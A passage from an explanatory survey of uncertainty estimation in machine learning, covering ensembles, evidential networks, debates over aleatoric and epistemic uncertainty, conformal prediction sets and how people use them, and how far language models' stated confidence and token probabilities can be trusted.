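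Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured disagreement in 72 comparisons of public language models and in 35 settings of small models they trained themselves. Disagreement and invisible error, the two parts of the excess loss, both shrink as models grow, but invisible error shrinks faster. In one family, where models of the same size differ only in their random seed, a tenfold increase in size cuts disagreement by about 31% and invisible error by about 42%. Disagreement therefore reveals a larger share of the excess loss in ensembles of larger models, though the estimate of that share depends on the minimum possible loss, which is uncertain.

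Some ensembles need less compute because their members share most of their training. Checkpoint ensembling, one of the baselines in *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025), averages the predictions of the last few saved versions of one model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that diversity falls predictably as members share more of their training before they separate, so these ensembles tend to understate model uncertainty.

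In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) argues that disagreement among ensemble members reflects the training procedure more than any lack of knowledge. In one type of training, which includes training across a great many tasks, the objective determines the right predictions so completely that all the members converge on them. When the right prediction is 50% because the data don't settle the question, the members all predict 50%, and their disagreement vanishes while the model uncertainty remains. In Young's experiments, the ensemble's estimate of model uncertainty fell by a factor of about a thousand while the true value stayed flat.

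The other type of training, in which networks fit a fixed dataset exactly, is closer to an ordinary deep ensemble. Young derives a formula for the disagreement in this case. The ensemble's variance on a new input is proportional to the square of the scale of the random starting weights, so doubling that scale quadruples the variance even when the data stay the same. These cases are idealised and do not contradict the finding that ensembles improve predictions, but they are a reason not to read the number of bits literally.

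### Methods that use a single pass

Running several networks is too slow for some uses, such as driving. Distance-aware networks instead estimate model uncertainty from how far an input lies from the training data. The classifier was almost certain of disease when the blood measurement was mistakenly entered as 100, but a simple distance check would have shown that the value was far above any in the training data.

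For images, methods that measure how far an input is from the training data use the network's internal features, because distances between raw pixels are a poor measure of similarity. But an ordinary network can discard whatever makes an image unusual and give it the same features as a familiar one. SNGP (Liu et al., 2020) limits how much each layer can distort distances and uses a last layer whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Other methods train the network with similar limits and estimate how densely the training examples fill each region of the feature space. These methods need only one network and one forward pass to make a prediction.

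Izmailov and colleagues included a detector based on distances between features in a test where networks trained on CIFAR-10 had to tell its photographs from pictures of house numbers. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.991, against 0.881 for HMC and 0.853 for the ensemble. On the harder task of recognising photographs from CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.882, 0.857 and 0.853 respectively. Measuring distance can therefore work better than a computationally intensive posterior for spotting unfamiliar inputs. But a network can also be wrong about familiar inputs, in regions where it had plenty of data. Distance-based scores also have no natural scale. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) note in the position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* that these scores depend on assumptions about how fast uncertainty should grow with distance.

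Evidential networks also need only one pass. They output a positive number for each answer, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over probabilities. The numbers behave roughly like counts of past cases. Outputs of 1 and 1 for "disease" and "no disease" give an average risk of 50% and treat every risk from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. Outputs of 50 and 50 also give an average of 50% but make risks far from it very unlikely. The mutual information is 0.28 bits for the first pair and 0.007 for the second, so a single network appears to provide an estimate of model uncertainty that would otherwise take an ensemble.

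Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, tested whether these numbers measure model uncertainty at all. They first proved that several popular training objectives, despite different justifications, amount to the same thing. For a patient with a true risk p, the outputs that minimise the objective are

1 + p/λ for disease and 1 + (1 − p)/λ for no disease

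where λ is a setting that the developer chooses. The size of the training set does not appear. With λ at 0.01 and a true risk of 5%, the ideal outputs are 6 and 96 however many patients the network has trained on, so the apparent model uncertainty never disappears. The setting can affect decisions as well. The predicted risk is 6/102, or 5.9%, but with λ at 0.1 the outputs become 1.5 and 10.5 and the predicted risk is 12.5%, above the treatment threshold of 10%.

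Experiments agreed with the proof. When Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on larger and larger samples of images, accuracy rose but the average mutual information on test images hardly changed. The estimate of data uncertainty varied with λ, even though data uncertainty should be a fixed property of the data.

Evidential networks have a good record at some tasks. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, note that many researchers consider them state of the art for detecting unfamiliar inputs and for choosing which examples to label. Shen and colleagues attribute this success to training that pushes the sum of the outputs up on familiar images. A low sum therefore helps identify unfamiliar images, whether or not it measures uncertainty correctly. They obtained better results by training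 many networks on random subsets of the data and then training one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The final network is fast, but training the others first requires extra computation.

### Whether the split makes sense

Even with a good method, estimates of data uncertainty and model uncertainty may rank inputs in nearly the same order. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mucsányi and colleagues, which found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the two estimates for methods ranging from deep ensembles to evidential networks. Estimates of data uncertainty were also about as good at detecting unfamiliar inputs as estimates of model uncertainty. One reason is that each network in an ensemble tends to give flatter probabilities on an unfamiliar image, which raises the expected entropy along with the disagreement between networks.

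In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue that there is a more basic problem: researchers use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more than two things. "Aleatoric uncertainty" can mean the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the expected entropy in the formula, or the entropy that a model's predictions would still have after unlimited data. These can all differ. For example, if a model is too simple to represent the real frequencies, its predictions may not match them even after unlimited data.

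In their view, the terms of the entropy formula are only estimates of what more data would achieve, and they can be very poor ones. For a coin about which we know nothing, so that every chance of heads from 0% to 100% is equally plausible, the formula gives 0.72 bits of data uncertainty and 0.28 bits of model uncertainty. If the coin is fair, the full 1 bit will remain even after unlimited tosses, but if it always lands heads, the tosses will remove all of the uncertainty. The figure of 0.28 is the average reduction over all the possible chances of heads, and it may be far from the reduction for this particular coin.

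Their alternative begins with the decision. Choose a loss for each action in each state, and define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. If the task is to predict a number and the loss is squared error, this definition gives the variance. If the task is to report a probability and the loss is logarithmic, it gives the entropy. For the treatment decision, with the earlier losses of 9 and 1, it gives

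h(p) = the smaller of 9p and 1 − p

This is 0.5 at a risk of 50% and peaks at 0.9 at a risk of 10%, the treatment threshold. The patient at 50% would rank as more uncertain by entropy, though this decision is harder for the patient at 10%.

The reducible part is then the expected fall in h after new data. For the patient with a 15% risk, where setting A gave 5% and setting B gave 45%, the uncertainty is now 0.85. If further data showed which setting was right, it would fall to 0.45 under A, where the hospital would withhold treatment, and to 0.55 under B, where it would treat. The average, with weights of 75% for A and 25% for B, is 0.475, so 0.375 is reducible, which equals the value of the information. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that the result depends on which data the hospital would collect, and that in practice a model has to predict those data, so this estimate can be wrong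 too.

Young proves how much the choice of data can matter. In a medical version of the proof's main example, a hospital's training scans all come from adults. In children, a certain shadow either always means disease or never does, and the adult scans don't show which. A child with the shadow should therefore get a risk estimate of 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy formula counts all of it as model uncertainty, because the two possible rules give risks of 100% and 0%. One diagnosed child with the shadow would remove this uncertainty, which even a million more adult scans would not reduce.

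Model uncertainty is usually defined as the part of uncertainty that more training data removes, and usually measured by mutual information. Young concludes that no classification can fit both the definition and the measure, and proposes a third category for uncertainty that only a different source of data can remove. If one scan in a thousand came from a child with the shadow, more data would eventually remove the uncertainty, but the hospital would need about a thousand scans to have a good chance of seeing even one of these.

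Other definitions conflict even when everyone agrees about the data. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a model that has narrowed the chance of an event to two possibilities, 0% and 100%. The entropy formula puts its model uncertainty at the maximum, while a rival definition, which counts how many possibilities remain, puts it close to the minimum because the model has ruled out everything in between. Chatbots make data and model uncertainty even harder to separate. An ambiguous question looks like a case of data uncertainty, because no amount of knowledge will answer it, but the chatbot could ask what the user meant. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the similar example of a coin toss, which looks random until someone measures the coin's motion precisely, and concludes that the distinction has a clear meaning only within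 a chosen model.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reply that the split does not need defending as a basic truth, because it follows from the choice of a loss. They swap the usual roles of the model and the real world. Instead of scoring the model's prediction against real outcomes, they imagine outcomes drawn from the model and score the true probabilities against them. For the logarithmic loss, the expected score is exactly

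bias + mutual information + expected entropy

Other losses give other measures, many of which researchers had already proposed separately. On this view, measures that give different results apply to different problems and do not contradict each other.

The bias term is the distance between the average prediction and the truth. For the networks that all predicted 5% when the risk was 15%, it is 0.07 bits, while the mutual information is zero. Computing it requires the true probabilities, which nobody knows when the system is in use. The reply explains where the two familiar terms come from, but it supports one of the critics' main warnings, that one cannot tell from a model's own uncertainty whether to trust it without some check against reality. Alamri and colleagues also mention a defence by Sale and colleagues (2026), who argue that the distinction is sound and the current mathematics is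 at fault.

The critics concede that the measures are useful for choosing which examples to label. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that choosing by mutual information produced better models than choosing by total entropy, even where total entropy was the better estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty. They suggest that mutual information works because it tracks how much the model will learn from the next few labels, and their simulations support this. Kirchhof and colleagues would also keep the two terms as a rough description of what a method is for, provided that researchers state exactly what they measure and why. That seems sensible for a hospital too, because a score that picks out useful scans to label may be a poor guide to which scans to send to a specialist. Only a test on each task will show whether the score works.

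### Whether Bayesian methods are worth their cost in large models

In the position paper *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI* (2024), Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues argue that the field concentrates too much on accuracy with large image and text datasets. They say this neglects uncertainty, scientific data, and systems that keep learning or choose their own training examples, and that Bayesian methods have advantages in all of these areas. The HMC results support part of their argument, since averaging over the posterior gave better predictions than ordinary training when the test data resembled the training data.

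The main argument against Bayesian inference is the computation and memory it requires. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* states that ordinary training scales to large networks and datasets and that Bayesian inference does not. In the test on Qwen2.5-32B, the Laplace approximation ran out of memory on a chip with 80 gigabytes, even with compressed weights and one input at a time, so the comparison had to leave it out.

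Newer methods need less computation because they treat only a small part of the model as uncertain. Developers often fine-tune a language model by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. *Bayesian-LoRA* puts a distribution over the added weights only. Training took 1.23 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 4.19 times for an older variational method. A developer can then merge the average of the added weights into the model to get answers at normal speed, or draw several samples of those weights when a question needs a better confidence estimate.

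These savings also limit what the method can detect. All the samples share their original weights, so they can differ only in what they learned during fine-tuning. If the original model never learned a fact about a drug, every sample will probably lack it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues expect LoRA ensembles to have this weakness because the members separate so late in training. They add that a full posterior over one architecture would still miss any error caused by the architecture being too small.

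Recalibrating a pretrained language model before fine-tuning may also bring little improvement. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated 45 versions of pretrained language models, the loss on new text fell by less than 0.34%. A developer who needs only a good probability for a fixed task can probably get one more easily from a pretrained model and a few hundred labelled cases. Bayesian methods and ensembles are easier to justify when the system can act on the disagreement among their predictions, for example by choosing which cases an expert should label next.

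## Prediction sets and guarantees of coverage

Ensembles and Bayesian networks output probabilities that are not guaranteed to be right. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, takes any trained network and returns a set of answers for each input. It guarantees that the set contains the true answer at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%. This rate is called the coverage.

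### How to build the sets

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs held-out labelled cases, as recalibration does. Suppose a hospital has 99 of these cases for the network that sorts skin images into moles, warts and melanomas, and accepts an error rate α of 10%.

The hospital first gives each image a score for how badly the network's output fits the true label. A common choice is one minus the probability of that label, so a melanoma to which the network gave a 30% chance of melanoma scores 0.70. The hospital then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

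k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

where n is the number of labelled cases and the brackets mean rounding up. Here k is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. For a new image, the hospital computes a score for every possible answer and keeps each answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.80, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 20%. An image with 93% for mole, 5% for wart and 2% for melanoma gets the set {mole}. An image with 55%, 30% and 15% for the same three answers gets {mole, wart}. Larger sets indicate more uncertainty.

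### Why the guarantee holds

The proof needs one condition, exchangeability. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) defines cases Z₁, …, Zₙ as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Names drawn from a hat without replacement are exchangeable but not independent, because each draw changes what is left, so exchangeability is the weaker condition.

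Suppose the new image and the 99 labelled ones are exchangeable. The network scores every image in the same way, so the 100 scores for the true labels are also exchangeable. If no two scores are equal, the new image's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the true label when that score is no higher than the 90th smallest of the other 99, which happens exactly when its rank among all 100 is 90 or lower. The probability of this is 90%.

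In general, the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k was rounded up. Ties can only raise this probability.

The proof assumes nothing about the quality of the network. A network that gave every answer the same probability would still reach its coverage, by putting all three answers in every set. The method must also return every possible answer when the sample is too small, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains. With 8 labelled cases and a 10% error rate, for example, k is 9, but there are only 8 scores. Avoiding this takes at least 9 labelled cases for an error rate of 10%, and at least 99 for 1%.

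The coverage guarantee is an average over random draws of both the labelled cases and the new case. A hospital normally computes its cut-off once, so an unlucky sample can leave it with lower coverage for as long as it uses that cut-off. If the images are independent, a cut-off computed from 99 labelled images gives coverage with a standard deviation of about three percentage points around 90%. With 999 images, the standard deviation is about one point.

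### Who is covered

The guarantee is marginal, meaning it averages over all patients. If 80% of patients are adults with 95% coverage and 20% are children with 70% coverage, overall coverage is 90%. Conditional coverage would mean 90% for each group or, ideally, for each individual patient. Researchers have proved that no method can usefully guarantee coverage for each individual patient without assumptions about the data.

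Coverage does differ between groups in practice. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) built prediction sets for the occupations of people in photographs, with 20 possible answers. Overall coverage was 89.7%, but it was 11.4 percentage points higher for the best-covered age group than for the worst. Computing a separate cut-off for each group reduced this gap to 2.6 points. This method requires enough labelled cases in every group, and it increased the largest difference in average set size between groups from 0.75 answers to 3.16.

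Coverage can also fail for everyone who has a particular disease. At the clinic in the earlier example, 2% of patients are ill, and the corrected risks are 5.2% and 0.6%. The true label therefore scores at most 0.052 for a healthy patient and at least 0.948 for an ill one. Since 98% of patients are healthy, allowing a 10% error rate will almost certainly put the cut-off at 0.052, and every patient then gets the set {no disease}. Coverage is 98%, above the promised 90%, but every ill patient's set omits the disease.

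The clinic could calibrate separately on ill and healthy patients, so that the sets of 90% of ill patients include the disease. But a fifth of the ill patients have an output of 0.6%, so reaching 90% requires including the disease in the set of every patient with that output. Every set would then contain both answers and give the clinic no information. Conformal prediction cannot make up for the network's failure to separate ill patients from healthy ones well enough.

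Prediction sets can be too large to use even when the network is accurate. The classifier in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) chose the correct label out of 1,000 for 82.5% of photographs. At about 95% coverage, more than half of its sets held at most one label, but about one in twenty held more than 60.

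Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces the chance of missing the true answer with an average loss. The loss can be any bounded number that never rises as the set grows. Suppose a network marks the region of a scan that may contain a tumour, and the loss is the share of the tumour outside that region. With 99 labelled scans and a target of 10%, the hospital picks the smallest regions for which

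(L₁ + … + L₉₉ + 1) / 100 ≤ 0.10

The extra 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new scan, so the 99 losses may sum to at most 9. If each loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this permits nine misses in 99, which gives the 90th smallest score again.

This version no longer guarantees anything about how the loss is spread. An average loss of 10% could mean that the network misses a tenth of every tumour or all of one tumour in ten. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) write in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that work on risk control does not explicitly discuss which actions the sets should inform.

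### When exchangeability fails

Blurred photographs from an ageing camera tend to have higher scores than the labelled ones, so a new score is no longer equally likely to take every rank, and the proof fails. Zhang and colleagues added blur, snow and frost effects to their photographs but kept the cut-off from clean ones. In informal checks on several selections of damaged images, coverage was about 80%, against a target of 95%. It might have fallen further if the sets had not grown. Among images that were hard for the classifier, the median set size was 15 labels for clean photographs and between 41 and 63 for damaged ones, depending on the type of damage.

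One response is to give some labelled cases more weight than others when computing the cut-off. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) analyses this approach. Giving recent cases more weight helps when the data drift slowly, but the hospital then effectively relies on fewer cases, and coverage can still fall below 90% if the recent cases differ from the next one.

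Adaptive conformal inference, from Gibbs and Candès in 2021, instead adjusts the error rate after each case:

new α = old α + γ · (0.10 − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the last set omitted the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. A miss lowers α by 0.9γ, which makes the next sets larger, and a success raises it by 0.1γ. These steps balance when there are nine successes for each miss, so the long-run error rate settles at 10% no matter how the data change.

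However, the guarantee applies only to average coverage over the long run. A system that returned every possible answer for nine out of ten patients and an empty set for the tenth would satisfy it. The method also needs the true answer soon after each prediction, but a diagnosis may take weeks to confirm.

A system's actions can also change the data, which researchers call performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of customers who alter their finances to suit a credit-scoring model, until the model stops working. A bank that computed its cut-off from earlier applicants would have no coverage guarantee for these customers. If it recalibrated on them, its approvals would change and applicants might adapt again. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) study models whose data changes both because of the model and for other reasons,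 and work out when repeated retraining can keep up. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies the problem for prediction sets.

Agents have this difficulty at every step. Lin and colleagues point out that many methods for estimating uncertainty assume independent cases from one fixed distribution, which generally does not hold for an agent that interacts with its environment. Suppose an agent reads scans and orders a blood test when it is unsure. It sees blood results only for the patients it was unsure about, and changing its rule for ordering tests changes which patients those are. Whole runs may still be exchangeable if the agent's rules stay fixed and one patient's care does not affect the next patient's. But then the 99 labelled cases must be 99 complete runs, and the coverage applies to the run's result, not to each step.

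### Sets for a risk-averse agent

A prediction set contains less information than a full list of probabilities, but it omits nothing useful to an agent that maximises value at risk instead of expected utility. An action's value at risk is the largest utility that it achieves with a probability of at least 1 − α.

An agent with a prediction set can use the max-min rule. For each action, it finds the lowest utility among the states in the set, then takes the action for which this lowest utility is highest. If the set contains the true state with 90% probability, the agent gets at least that utility with 90% probability.

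Simeone gives a short proof that the right prediction set leads to the best possible value at risk. The proof starts with the best action and the utility ν that it achieves with a probability of at least 1 − α. The set contains every state in which this action gives at least ν. By the definition of ν, the set has the required coverage, and the action's worst result within it is at least ν. The max-min rule applied to this set therefore does as well as an agent that knew all the probabilities.

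This proof assumes that the required coverage holds for each observation, which conformal prediction cannot guarantee. Kiyani and colleagues prove a version for marginal coverage, where the 90% coverage holds over all patients together and the agent maximises the average of the utilities it can guarantee. They also show that if the agent knows only the sets and their marginal coverage, the max-min rule is the best protection against the worst data distribution consistent with that coverage. An agent that maximises expected utility needs calibrated probabilities instead.

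Value at risk is an odd measure of caution, however, because it ignores how bad the outcomes are in the excluded 10% of cases. Suppose a patient has an 8% risk of disease, and the losses are again 9 for a missed disease and 1 for a needless treatment. Withholding treatment leads to no loss with a probability of 92%, so at an error rate of 10% the risk-averse agent withholds it. The agent would still withhold treatment if a missed disease had a loss of 900, even though maximizing expected utility would then lower the risk threshold for treatment from 10% to 0.1%. To make the agent more careful, someone has to lower α to a value that reflects the losses from errors.

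Kiyani and colleagues use the utilities to design the sets themselves. Their method, Risk-Averse Calibration, starts from the network's probabilities and gives higher coverage to the patients for whom raising coverage reduces utility the least. It then uses labelled cases to adjust a single parameter so that overall coverage meets the target. They tested it on chest X-rays with four possible conditions and four actions: no action, antibiotics, quarantine or more tests.

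Maximising expected utility with calibrated probabilities gave the highest average utility, but it chose no action for more than 60% of the patients who had COVID-19. Risk-Averse Calibration, with an error rate of 2%, reduced that share to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%.

The utilities may explain much of this difference. For a patient with COVID-19, no treatment scored 0 out of 10 and more tests scored 8, while for a healthy patient, no action scored 10 and more tests only 4. With these numbers, a patient who is either healthy or has COVID-19 should get more tests only if the risk of COVID-19 exceeds 43%, a threshold few doctors would accept. A larger penalty for untreated disease would also have reduced the missed cases, without changing the decision rule.

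### How people use sets

In many hospitals, a doctor would receive the prediction set and choose the action. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman et al., 2025) accepts that when several labels fit the evidence, a set may show this more clearly than a single answer with a confidence score. But it argues that the best way for a person to use the set is not well defined. A doctor with calibrated probabilities and a known utility for each outcome can choose the action with the highest expected utility. A set does not show which of its labels are more probable, and the 90% coverage guarantee is not the probability that this particular set contains the correct label.

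In the earlier example, the set {mole, wart} omitted a 15% chance of melanoma, which was above the treatment threshold of 10%. A doctor who saw the probabilities would treat, but one who saw only the set would probably not.

Hullman and colleagues also ask how to design sets for experts who have information that the model lacks. If the patient mentions that the mark has grown in the past month, the doctor could raise a 15% probability, but a set contains no probabilities to adjust. The 90% coverage guarantee also does not apply specifically to patients whose marks have grown.

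Experiments suggest that prediction sets can still help people make decisions. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: recognising objects in photographs shown for a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in online comments, or classifying names in sentences. Within each task, some participants had no help, some saw the model's top three answers, and some saw conformal sets calibrated to the same coverage. The sets led to higher accuracy than the top three answers on all three tasks, but did not consistently save time.

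People were most accurate when the set held a single answer. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed lists of three answers, but the model's top answer alone was right 67.2% of the time. The model alone was also more accurate than people with sets on the name task. The trial shows that sets of varying size are better than lists of fixed length, but not whether they are better than calibrated probabilities, because nobody in the trial saw probabilities.

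Zhang and colleagues recruited 600 people to label 16 photographs each, with no help, the model's top answer, its top ten answers or a conformal set. Both the top answer and the top ten came with the model's probabilities. On damaged photographs that were easy for the model, people's accuracy was 90% with the top answer, 86% with the top ten and 80% with conformal sets. The results were different on damaged photographs that were hard for the model.

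| Average size of the set | No help | Top answer | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| 91 labels | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

In the first row, sets were clearly the best form of help. In the second, people did as well without help as with sets, and the model's top answers made them do worse. The sets had an advantage in both rows because they contained the true label for 90% of these photographs, while the model's top ten answers contained it for 60% in the first row and 20% in the second. No theorem guarantees such high coverage on damaged images. The true label was also easy to overlook in a long list, and people chose it only about half the time even at 90% coverage.

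A stricter design allows people to choose only from the prediction set. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez in which this restriction made decisions more accurate than a free choice when the model was well calibrated. However, it would also prevent a doctor from diagnosing a melanoma if the set omitted it.

Equal coverage for different groups does not guarantee equal help. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues gave people prediction sets in three tasks and compared their accuracy with that of people who had no help. In the task with photographs of people at work, sets with a single cut-off raised the odds of a correct answer by 34% when the person shown was younger and by 8% when the person was older. With a separate cut-off for each age group, the odds rose by 37% for the younger group and fell by 9% for the older one. Many of the individual estimates are uncertain,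 but separate cut-offs made the benefit less equal in all three tasks.

Set size seems to be the reason. The model was less accurate on the older group, so equal coverage required larger sets for that group, and people find larger sets less useful. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues recommend equal set sizes instead. That would help the groups more equally, but the sets for the older group would omit the true answer more often.

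## How language models express uncertainty, and how far it can be trusted

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, a softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the question and the tokens before it. This is the probability that the model writes that exact string, and it can be very different from the probability that the answer is right.

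One reason is that many strings have the same meaning. Suppose a user asks which vitamin prevents scurvy, and a model assigns a probability of 40% to "Vitamin C", 30% to "Ascorbic acid", 20% to "It's vitamin C" and 10% to "Vitamin D". No string has more than 40%, although the model gives the right answer 90% of the time. Longer answers make the problem worse. A correct sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of only about 12%.

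The other reason is that a language model learns which text is likely, and likely text need not be true. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a sentence saying that a named person ate a tuna sandwich for lunch. "Sandwich" is a good prediction after "tuna", but if a model makes up such a sentence about a real person, it will almost always be false. They also point out that trigram models, an old design that predicts each word from the two before it, are naturally calibrated at the token level but write mostly gibberish.

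### Four sources of confidence

Token probabilities are easiest to use when each answer can be worded in only one way. If a question has options A to D and the model must reply with one letter, the softmax gives one probability per answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) extended this to free text by showing a model its own answer, asking whether it was true or false, and reading off the probability of "true".

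*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) tested answer-token probabilities on visual tasks such as judging differences in size. Among images of similar difficulty, the model Gemma 3 12B was right more often when its answer had a higher probability, so the probability reflected more than the image's difficulty.

For longer answers, developers can average the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This works poorly when the model reasons in writing first. If the reasoning ends with "so it must have been 1947", the model will give the answer "1947" a probability close to 1, however weak the reasoning was.

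A user can also ask any chatbot, including one that hides its token probabilities, to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 along with its answer. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested this with two families of models on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.96 for one model and 0.94 for the other, but these figures are imprecise because the models made only nine and eight errors. Asking about the same answers in equivalent words changed the stated confidence by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. With a cut-off of 80%, these shifts changed 4% to 9% of the decisions.

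On a less familiar task, stated confidence was nearly useless because it depended more on the model than on whether the answer was right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to judge which text came from a 17-year-old. The correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.12 for Claude Fable 5. It was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, which were more confident on average when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88 and hardly varied.

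A user can estimate a language model's uncertainty by asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and checking how often the answers match. The model does not have to give a confidence number. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, groups the answers by meaning and then applies the entropy formula from the section on data and model uncertainty to the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge.

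Suppose ten answers to the scurvy question match the probabilities above: four are "Vitamin C", three "Ascorbic acid", two "It's vitamin C" and one "Vitamin D". The entropy of the four strings is 1.85 bits. Grouping the answers by meaning puts nine in one group and one in another, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. If the ten answers had been four different dates in the same proportions, the entropy would stay at 1.85 bits after grouping.

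Comparing repeated answers can expose invented facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one of the paper's authors, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. But this comparison cannot expose an error the model makes every time. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, all the extra samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. With three extra samples, agreement had an AUROC of 0.77 for one model and 0.79 for the other, well below the AUROC of stated confidence. Semantic entropy can also be high when nothing is wrong, as when a user asks for one symptom of scurvy and the samples name several correct ones.

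The fourth source is the network's internal activity. To build a probe, a developer runs the model on questions with known answers and records the activity of one layer as a list of numbers. Logistic regression then finds the weighted sum of these numbers that best predicts whether the model's answer is correct. Internal activity can also predict how the model will judge its own answers. *The Value Axis* (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether its answers to competition maths problems were correct. A single direction in the activity just before the reply separated the problems where it usually replied "yes" from the others, with an AUROC above 0.75. This is evidence about the model's stated belief, which may be wrong.

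*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared several sources of confidence on one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers had trained it by reinforcement learning. The model tried out answers, receiving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training made the highly rewarded answers more probable. The questions came from HotpotQA, where the model must combine facts from several paragraphs, and the researchers had removed some of the relevant paragraphs. The model answered 63.0% of these questions correctly, and 53.9% of questions from six other datasets.

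| Source of confidence | AUROC on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | AUROC on other datasets | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Second model trained to predict errors | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

The stated number's ECE equals the model's error rate on both sets of questions, as it would if every stated number were 100%. Token probabilities were almost as badly calibrated but ranked the HotpotQA answers best, so recalibration on labelled cases could have made them useful there. The probe and the second model were trained on labelled HotpotQA answers, and their calibration was much worse on other questions.

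### What tuning does to calibration

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict a large body of text, using the logarithmic loss. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated after pretraining on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. This worked fairly well, but the predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

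Next, developers tune the model to be a useful assistant, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which they prefer, and that network's score becomes the reward. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes reliability diagrams for a multiple-choice test before and after this stage. The pretrained model's points lie close to the diagonal, and the tuned model's points lie clearly further from it.

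A small example shows why this can happen. Suppose the evidence makes A right with a probability of 60% and B with 40%. The logarithmic loss is lowest when the model gives A 60%. Now let the reward be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let the model answer A with probability a. The expected reward is

0.6a + 0.4(1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.2a

The expected reward is highest when a, the probability of answering A, is 1, so training pushes the model towards always answering A. The model then gives the best answer, but its token probability no longer reflects the 40% chance of error. Human preferences are a more complicated reward, and developers usually penalise large departures from the pretrained model, which limits this effect.

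A tuned model may still state a reasonable confidence level. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that the stated confidence of models tuned on human feedback was better calibrated than their token probabilities. But Damani and colleagues' own table shows that this doesn't hold for every kind of tuning.

### Why a calibrated model invents facts

Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala proved that a pretrained model that is calibrated in a particular sense would hallucinate even if its training data were perfect. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts.

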